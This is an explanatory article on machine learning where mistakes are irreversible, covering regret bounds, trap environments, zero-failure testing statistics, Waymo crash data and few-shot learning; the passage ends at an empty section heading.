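# Learning continuously or from very few examples where mistakes cannot be undone

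## What makes learning hard when a mistake cannot be undone?

Most machine learning systems improve by trial and error. A program takes an action or makes a prediction, receives some measure of how good the result was, and adjusts itself so that good results become more common. This works well for a program that plays chess, because it can lose a game and start the next one from the same position. It works much less well for a surgical robot that would have to learn which cuts are fatal by making them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They call any such irreparable error a catastrophe, whether it causes a single death, a wrecked machine or a disaster on the scale of a society.

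### Basic terms

Researchers usually describe learning by action with a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in some state (for a car, its position and speed, the road, the other traffic) and picks an action. The action yields a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and moves the learner to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. At the start the learner knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities, so at every step it can either take the action that looks best so far or explore, which means trying an action to learn its effect.

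Regret measures how much worse a learner did than a reference policy, usually the best one, over the whole period of learning. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner define it for T steps as T times the best achievable average reward per step, minus the learner's total reward. Because the count starts at the first step, the regret of a robot surgeon that reaches a perfect policy after ten deaths still includes those deaths. The usual theorem in this field establishes "sublinear" regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

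Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new data after deployment, whereas many systems are trained first and then run unchanged. The system may store what it learns in its weights (the model's numerical parameters) or in a separate memory. Every trial after deployment happens in the real world, for example on a public road or with a patient. The world may also change while the system is learning, so an action that was harmless last year may now be harmful.

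People use "one-shot" to mean two different things. One-shot and few-shot learning mean learning a new class, task or rule from one or a few examples, as when a program recognises a rare bird species after seeing a single photograph of it. In a single-attempt problem, nobody resets the learner and a catastrophe ends the attempt. The bird program has little data but can guess wrong a thousand times without much harm. A learner with a single attempt may have millions of data points and still fail because it lacks one fact that only a catastrophe would reveal. Some systems have both problems, such as a medical program that encounters a new disease in a living patient.

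### Heaven or Hell

A small example that Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows the core difficulty. A learner has two actions, left and right, and has tried neither. One leads to a state with high reward at every step (say 1 point), and the other leads to a state with no reward. The learner can never leave either state, and nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes the two actions.

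Suppose the learner picks left with probability p. If left is Heaven, the learner goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p) × T. If right is Heaven, its expected regret is p × T. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the two worlds. No choice of p avoids this, and more computation doesn't help, because the learner has no information about which side is Heaven before it chooses. It finds out after one step, when it can no longer switch.

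If the learner can walk back and nothing else changes, it tries left, sees a reward of 0, then goes right and collects 1 point per step from then on. The mistake uses up a step or two out of T. The learner knows no more at the start than it did when it could not return, so the entire difference in reward comes from whether it can go back.

The usual principle of exploration, optimism in the face of uncertainty, makes learning harder when mistakes cannot be undone. The learner assumes that each action is as good as the evidence so far allows, then takes the one that looks best. The algorithm in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives an action never tried in a given state the highest total reward that an attempt at the task could yield. Once the action has been tried, the algorithm adds a bonus to its estimated value, and in the simpler of its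 two versions the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tries. Optimism is efficient because the learner either guesses right and earns a high reward or quickly finds out that it guessed wrong, but this reasoning assumes that the learner can recover from a wrong guess.

Optimism can fail when a learner has a familiar action that earns 0.5 points per step and leaves every option open, and a single untried action that may be Heaven or Hell. An optimistic learner values the untried action at 1 and the familiar one at 0.5, so it takes the untried one. It would do so even if Hell were 99 times as likely as Heaven, because Heaven remains possible until the first try. Liaw and Plaut (2026) conclude in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a learner in such settings should be pessimistic and prefer inaction to risky action when evidence is insufficient. A pessimistic learner values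 the untried action at 0 and keeps taking the familiar one.

But if the untried action would have led to Heaven, a pessimist loses half a point per step forever, and its regret grows in proportion to T, just as an optimist's does in Hell. Pessimism also requires a harmless option to fall back on. The original problem offers only two unknown doors, so a pessimist does no better there than any other agent. Even doing nothing may be a bad choice for a car in the fast lane or a robot halfway through an operation.

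### What standard theory assumes

Even if the problem is hopeless in general, many theorems about learning in MDPs succeed because they rest on an assumption that rules it out. This assumption takes several forms.

The simplest way to limit the harm from a mistake is to assume periodic resets. Azar and colleagues divide learning into episodes of H steps, with a reset before each one. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a completely ruined episode loses at most H points. This assumption fits a video game or a simulator, but not cases where the damage lasts after the episode ends, as it does when a patient or a pedestrian is hurt.

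Other theorems don't require resets but assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. Auer and colleagues measure how far apart states can be by the diameter D of an MDP, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of at most about D × S × √(A × T) after T steps, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, for S states and A actions. The bound grows with D because an exploratory step may land the learner in a bad part of the MDP, from which it can return to a good part in about D steps. If the learner can crash and never recover, D is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

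Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this reachability assumption ergodicity (other authors reserve the word for stricter conditions) and paraphrase it as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after crashing. They argue that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

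When a learner's actions have no lasting effect on its situation, Liaw and Plaut point out, it is enough to assume that losses are bounded. If no step can lose more than 1 point, trying every action once loses at most as many points as there are actions. This assumption rules out unlimited harm. Even a fatal crash can be assigned a finite loss, say a million ordinary points, and the losses rescaled to fit the assumption. But a typical regret bound then grows from √T to a million times √T, so it guarantees an average regret below one ordinary point per step only after a million squared, or 10¹², steps, which is too late to help the first passengers.

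The last device keeps the traps in the world but changes how the learner is scored. It compares the learner with the best that anyone could still do from the state the learner has already reached, rather than with what the best policy would have achieved from the beginning. A learner in Hell then performs perfectly, since every action there is equally worthless. Standard online learning, in which a learner responds to a stream of inputs one at a time, does something similar. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, it always judges the learner and the reference policy on the same inputs, so it does not consider whether a better policy would have led to better inputs.

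### Enough exploration finds every trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this forgiving standard does not permit safe behaviour. They consider agents that must cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no restarts and no guarantee of seeing the same state twice. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, the gap between its prospects and the best prospects available from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average of the gap over time shrink to zero.

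The theorem for strongly optimal agents is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, from some time on, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward for ever, an assumption named No Heaven in the paper.

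The proof relies on the agent's inability to rule anything out. Suppose the agent has tried some behaviour, such as driving at full speed towards a cliff edge, exactly seven times and then never again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far and in which the eighth try brings maximal reward for ever. An agent that must become optimal in that environment too has to make the eighth try. The same argument applies to the ninth try and every later one. If each try carries at least a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving a hundred tries is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving five hundred is below 1%.

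Cohen and colleagues stress that asymptotic optimality is a modest requirement, since it requires only that the agent eventually act well from wherever it has ended up. Sublinear regret is stricter because it requires the agent to eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning. Agents built to achieve sublinear regret in forgiving environments were already well known to fall into traps when traps exist, but even the weaker requirement is fatal. This result applies to every asymptotically optimal agent that existed in 2020, even in environments where the No Heaven assumption fails. Of the three such agents the paper reviews, one draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one, and the other two explore by seeking out whatever they expect to learn the most from.

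The theorem covers what eventually happens, but not when, so an agent might serve for a very long time before its ruin. "Incapacitated" is also a loose label. The paper concedes that destruction could become inaccessible for obscure reasons that have little to do with real incapacity, and an agent that had made its surroundings permanently safe would also meet the mathematical definition. Most importantly, the result depends on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, and an agent with stronger beliefs about the world can stop exploring.

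The paper works through such a case. Action 0 always gives half a point. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown date and a full point from then on, and the agent initially believes with probability 1/2 that the date never comes. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A plan that tries action 1 once early on has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date never comes rises to 102/103, and one more try is then worth at most about 0.455. So it settles for the half point and may miss out on a full point forever. AIXI, an idealised agent that applies the same Bayesian reasoning to all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal for this kind of reason, and Cohen and colleagues find its behaviour reasonable. But AIXI is only as safe as its initial beliefs, and it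 would drive off a cliff if it started out believing that this probably led to Heaven.

### Average error and total error

A 1% error rate means about 100 errors over 10,000 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each error does. A translation program that gets 100 sentences out of 10,000 slightly wrong is a good program. But if any error ends the attempt, what matters is the chance of completing all 10,000 steps without an error, not the average error rate. That chance is the product of the chances of surviving each step, which is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

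Far smaller risks also add up. At a constant risk of one in a million per step, the chance of survival falls as follows.

| Steps | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

To keep the total risk at 1% over a million steps, the risk per step has to be about one in a hundred million.

A learner may reduce its risk of a fatal mistake at each step as it learns, but even a risk that shrinks towards zero does not guarantee survival. If the risk at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step, the chance of surviving through step T is exactly 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows. If the risk is 1/t², the chance of survival never falls below one half. The average risk per step goes to zero in both cases, so a theorem showing only that this average vanishes would not distinguish between the two learners.

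A guarantee of sublinear regret does little to ensure safety. A learner that makes √T errors in T steps meets this guarantee, but it makes 100 errors in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the number of accidents grows tenfold. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore aim for "subconstant" regret, where the total, not only the average, goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows. They score the learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Each chance is conditional on no catastrophe so far, so the product is correct even if the risks are not independent. They also assume that the learner never sees these chances, as in the real world, where one observes whether a catastrophe has occurred but not how probable it was.

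Rewards show the same difference between average and total. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, averaging about 89 points against 80, but that average covers only robots still running at the start of the trip. A robot on the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and from the 23rd trip onwards the safe route has the higher expected total. In this example, comparing expected totals over enough trips corrects the mistake of looking only one trip ahead.

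Their other example is more troubling because maximising long-run expected value is itself a mistake. A player starts with 100 points and repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. The expected total grows by 5% per round, so a learner that maximises expected return should stake everything every round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 points into 90. After 100 rounds the expected total is about 13,000 points, but the typical player has about half a point left, because a few enormous winners account for nearly all of the average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on a version of this game, in which the player could choose what fraction to stake, lost less than a player who stakes everything but still ended with fewer points than it started with. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic when the average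 over many parallel runs equals the average along one long run. A learner with a single attempt gets only one run, so it should not maximise the average over many runs when the two averages differ.

### Safety knowledge from other sources

If a learner cannot afford to discover the fatal actions by trying them, the information has to come from somewhere else.

Prior knowledge is the most direct source. If the designers know the exact safety constraint, they can write it in, which removes the Heaven or Hell problem for the actions it covers. More often they know only a fallback policy, a safe but less useful behaviour such as stopping or doing nothing, and the learner has to work out when to use it.

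A learner can judge an action before trying it by comparing it with known cases. The common mathematical form of this idea is the Lipschitz assumption, that outcomes change at a bounded rate as situations change, so similar situations have similar outcomes. The learner can use this assumption to build up a safe set, the actions or states it can certify as safe from current evidence. Human beginners do this informally. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who lifts a radio-controlled helicopter barely off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough that it would still land safely if switched off. The approach can fail if the measure of similarity misses a difference that matters. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray, of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat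 two very different cases as alike. The learner may also have no similar case to consult when a situation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in which it was trained.

A supervisor can supply information missing from the learner's own experience. In the theoretical work the supervisor is usually a mentor who, when asked, shows the learner what to do in the present situation, and some of the strongest guarantees in the field depend on one. The mentor does not have to understand every danger. Cohen and colleagues remark that in complex environments a human may never take certain very dangerous sequences of actions, because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and yet be unable to recognise them as dangerous. That favours letting the mentor act over asking the mentor to veto the learner's actions. But Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the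 number of such systems grows.

Engineers can also leave the learner unchanged and add a separate, simpler mechanism that monitors it and overrides it before it leaves safe limits. This approach, called run-time assurance, requires correctly stated limits and a warning early enough for the override to work.

Finally, the trials can take place in a simulator or a closed laboratory, where the learner can be reset and the standard theorems apply. A driving program can crash repeatedly in a simulator, but moving the program to real roads is difficult. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet situations in deployment that its training did not contain, and that models often behave unpredictably in those situations.

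## How much does a record without failures prove?

The survival figures in the previous section are based on a known risk per step. In practice nobody knows that risk, so engineers infer it from past trials. If one failure would be catastrophic, the best record they can hope for contains no failures. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record.

### The rule of three

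Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is unlikely if p is high, so statisticians usually reject any p that gives the record a chance below 5%. The highest p they keep solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this limit is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

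If a surgical robot has performed 20 operations without a death, the rule gives a bound of 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%), so the robot might still kill one patient in eight. After 3,000 operations without a death, the bound falls to 0.1%. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, counting each hour as a trial, the robot would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

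The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record of n trials without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate is below 3/n with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the trials began. The bound is lowest when there are no failures, and one failure in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

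### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Some industries require failure rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, which they consider reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

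In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test for such a rate. They consider a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. If engineers tested one copy, they would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

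Engineers normally repair software when it fails, so Butler and Finelli also examined whether the trend of improvement could replace some testing. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to these results and assumed that the trend would continue. For a flight controller that handles ten inputs per second, the requirement is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug is so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

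Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in data from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

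Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't shorten the testing needed to show ultra-reliability. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Confirming the 100,000-hour rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure for each version, which 100 copies could complete in about four months. But experiments have found that versions fail together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. To measure how often two good versions fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would test a single ultra-reliable program.

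Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the main doubt may then be whether the test set-up is trustworthy, including the program that marks each output as right or wrong. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that this limit is a fixed figure such as one in 10,000.

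Machine learning starts from much higher error rates. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards for critical subsystems can call for failure rates below one in a billion. The report describes this gap as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two rates measure different things, since a car that misreads one image of a pedestrian may read the next one correctly, but a safe car would still need far more than a good image classifier.

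### What 271 million driverless miles support

Cars have an easier standard to meet than airliners, because human drivers crash fairly often. In the United States in 2013, they caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to support each of three claims about these rates with 95% confidence. The first row of the table uses the exact form of the rule of three.

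| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference. Detecting smaller differences takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate 215 billion miles for a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers. When they wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

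Google's project later became Waymo, which reports driving over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. That distance exceeds every figure in the injury column but none in the death column. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts at 55 fewer. These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

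Chance cannot explain differences of this size, so the main doubt is about the estimate for human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction for injury crashes never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) adds that the comparison leaves out freeways, that the areas get almost no snow, and that Waymo cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

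The comparison depends heavily on the choice of roads. Waymo's record is 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, only slightly below the 0.77 reported injuries per million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for the whole country. The national figure is low partly because it includes freeways, which have fewer injuries per mile, and omits unreported injuries. City streets are the fairer comparison for a city taxi, but the 82% figure depends on estimating their crash rate correctly.

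Independent research supports Waymo's estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figures for total crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. Results varied by city, and in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

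Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who argue that the improvement mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They may be right, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average driver still benefits from the lower crash rate. David Harkey, the institute's president, warns that the present system of collecting data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

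The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a September 2025 collision in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Even if that was the only death, a fleet as deadly as the average driver would have at most one death over that distance about one time in five. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

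Waymo added about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026. At that pace, the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% lower death rate would take 55 years. If its cars have halved the death rate, one to two billion miles would be enough, and the fleet could cover them within ten years.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three does not account for what engineers knew before the first trial. In Bayesian statistics, engineers express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results to get a posterior.

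Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge of a system. After seeing it run for t hours without a failure, this observer should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. In a simple version of their model for a better-informed observer, t hours of testing without a failure add exactly t hours to the time the system has an even chance of running failure-free. An engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore believe before the test that the system has even odds of running for 999,000. Almost all the engineer's confidence comes from that prior belief, so it needs a sound scientific basis.

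Few engineers could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Researchers in software reliability therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state one limited belief they can defend and then calculate with the least favourable prior that agrees with it.

Suppose they want to be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. From its design and development history, they are already 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where the system misses the target but still has the best chance of producing a clean record. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the target is

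0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% at n = 830, compared with about 3,000 trials under the rule of three. The number depends heavily on the initial belief.

| Initial confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row the engineers need no trials, because they assumed the conclusion. In the first two rows they need more trials than under the rule of three, because the method uses the worst case for everything they left unstated. The method therefore shows how the result depends on prior belief, but not whether that belief is justified. It also doesn't make ultra-high reliability testable. If every rate in the example were a million times lower and each trial lasted an hour, a 90% initial confidence would still leave about 95,000 years of testing,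 down from about 340,000.

The 90% might come from the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give exactly 90%. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. It also assumes that the developer knows the earlier systems succeeded, which is hard to establish when success means an extremely low failure rate.

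### When the system or its surroundings change

These calculations assume that neither the system nor the conditions it works in change during or after the trials. A continually learning system changes by design, and those conditions often change too.

Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure but receives an update after every 300. The rule of three still gives a bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate of the ten versions. But the newest version has only 300 trials of its own, so its bound is 1%. If the system updates itself after every trial, each version has at most one trial, and a single clean trial shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Butler and Finelli observe that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing than a stable one, because testers have to estimate the rate at each point.

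Engineers could instead test the learning process as a whole. In each trial, they would start a fresh copy and let it learn for its entire working life. The rule of three applies to such trials, but showing that at most one copy in 1,000 ever causes a catastrophe would take 3,000 complete lifetimes under realistic conditions.

Changing conditions can undermine a record even if the system stays the same. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in snow. The full record supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the rate in snow could still be almost 10%. If the operator then moves the system to a city where half the trips are in snow, the overall rate could be nearly 5%, about fifty times the original bound. The National Academies note that traditional machine learning assumes inputs keep following the same statistical pattern, and that both its algorithms and its theory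 break down when the pattern changes.

Old trials can still count as evidence after an update, but only as far as an argument links the new system to the old one. For example, if engineers change a vehicle's passenger map screen, which runs on separate hardware with no connection to the brakes, the old braking record remains good evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument when the parts of a system interact in simple, well-understood ways. They are much more cautious about complex software, where a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse that fault makes the system. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

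The argument is especially hard to make for a neural network. Retraining can alter millions of weights, and engineers cannot yet inspect them to see which behaviour has changed. Rerunning the old tests can catch some failures, but a test of a few thousand trials will probably miss a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million.

Small doubts about each update also accumulate. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the original system meets its target, and 90% confident that any one update preserves its safety. If the risks of the updates are independent and nobody collects new evidence, their confidence that the system still meets its target falls to about 86% after one update and 33% after ten. With 99% confidence in each update, it falls to about 86% after ten updates and 35% after a hundred. A system that updates every day would reach a hundred updates in just over three months.

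## What can a system reliably learn from one or a few examples?

A program can learn to recognise a bird species from a single photograph because earlier learning has already ruled out almost all the possible ways of sorting birds. It needs the photograph only to select among the few that remain. Showing that a system rarely fails, however, takes thousands of trials.

### How one example can be enough

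Suppose a message uses a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, for example turning A into D and B into E. There are only 25 possible shifts, so knowing what one coded letter stands for is enough to work out the whole code. If the cipher can rearrange the alphabet in any order, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible codes, and knowing one letter leaves the other 25 unknown.

The difference comes entirely from what the codebreaker assumed beforehand. Someone who wrongly assumes a shift cipher will decode the message with full confidence and get about 24 of the other 25 letters wrong. The one known pair fits both kinds of cipher, so the codebreaker can't use it to detect the mistake.

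Learning theory has a general formula for how many examples a learner needs. Call each possible rule a hypothesis, and let |H| be the number of hypotheses the learner considers. Assume that one of them is correct, and that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases. Let e be the highest error rate the learner can tolerate, and d the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Any hypothesis that fits all m examples is then good enough, except with probability d, if

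m ≥ (1/e) × (ln|H| + ln(1/d)).

A hypothesis with an error rate above e fits one random example with a probability below 1 − e, so it fits all m with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−e × m). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H| × exp(−e × m). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

With 1,000 hypotheses, an error rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 9,900 examples. Raising the number of hypotheses to a million adds only about 6,900 examples, but reducing the error rate tenfold multiplies the number required by ten. With a single hypothesis, the formula reduces to 3/e, which is the rule of three.

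The formula gives about 6,200 letters for the shift cipher, although one is enough. It has to cover the worst case, where hypotheses agree almost everywhere and random examples rarely tell them apart. Any two shifts give different results for every letter, so one example identifies the right shift. In general, one example is enough when every remaining hypothesis predicts a different answer for it. A yes-or-no answer can only split the hypotheses into two groups, so even with perfectly chosen questions, a learner needs ten such answers to guarantee finding the right hypothesis among 1,000.

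Dangerous situations are often close to the worst case for learning from examples. Two driving rules might agree on every ordinary road and differ only on icy bridges. Even a thousand examples from ordinary roads would not show which rule is safe.

### Comparing a new case with a stored one

Image programs usually learn from one example by comparison. A siamese network consists of two copies of a neural network with the same weights. Each copy turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Engineers train the network on many pairs of images, so that images of the same class get similar features and images of different classes get dissimilar ones. To add a class later, they don't have to change the weights; they store one image of the class, and the program compares new images with it.

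*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced a method that extends this to several examples per class. The program averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. With one example per class, the prototype is that example's features. To turn distances into probabilities, the program computes exp(−distance) for each class and divides it by the sum of these values over all classes.

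Suppose a program describes each photograph with two features and stores one photograph of each of three birds. A new photograph has features (2, 2).

| Bird | Stored features | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | (1, 4) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4.7% |
| Kestrel | (3, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 95.3% |
| Owl | (5, 5) | 9 + 9 = 18 | below 0.0001% |

The program outputs "kestrel". If someone then gives it a photograph of an aeroplane, with features (10, −6), the squared distances are 181, 98 and 146, so it again outputs "kestrel", this time with a probability of almost exactly 100%. The probabilities only compare the three birds with one another, so they cannot show that the picture is out-of-distribution and resembles none of them.

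Snell and colleagues tested their method on handwritten characters and on photographs of objects, each time asking the network to choose among five classes that were absent from its training. With one example per class, they report 98.8% accuracy on the characters but only 49.4% on the photographs, where guessing would give 20%. Five examples per class raised accuracy on the photographs to 68.2%. Handwritten characters vary in a few regular ways, which the network could learn from other alphabets. Two photographs of the same kind of dog may differ in almost everything else in the image. The network was also very small by today's standards, so the gap between the two tests matters more than the scores.

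Even this modest ability required a lot of earlier data. The network trained on 38,400 images, 600 from each of 64 other classes, before it could compare new objects in photographs.

### Learning how to learn

Snell and colleagues trained their network on thousands of small practice tests, each with a different selection of classes. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks to learn the next one quickly. Prototypical networks suit classification, but *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that they do not readily apply outside supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the correct answer).

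A more general method is to learn good starting weights. For each practice task, the system adjusts a copy of its current weights using a few examples, then tests that copy on other examples from the same task. It then changes the starting weights so that the adjusted copies would have done better. After many practice tasks, the system can often learn a new task with only a small adjustment. It has in effect learned its prior assumptions from the practice tasks, so it will generalise badly if the new task breaks a pattern that all the practice tasks shared.

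Language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user might give a model two English words with their French translations, followed by a third English word, and the model will usually reply in French. Its weights stay the same, and the examples affect only the current conversation. The model already knew French, so the examples only had to indicate which ability to use.

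Examples can also mislead a system, because one or two rarely show where a rule stops applying. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a test in which all the examples follow an artificial rule, but the final question calls for the real answer. A model that gives the artificial answer has learned the rule correctly but used it where it doesn't apply.

Models do much worse when the prompt contains knowledge that is new to them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents written by experts, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual of an invented product. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was only 11.8% for tasks that required finding a pattern in experimental data or working out how a simulated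 environment behaves. These scores date from February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so current results may be higher. The documents are also far longer than a single example, so their length and complexity explain part of the difficulty.

### Training a language model on one problem

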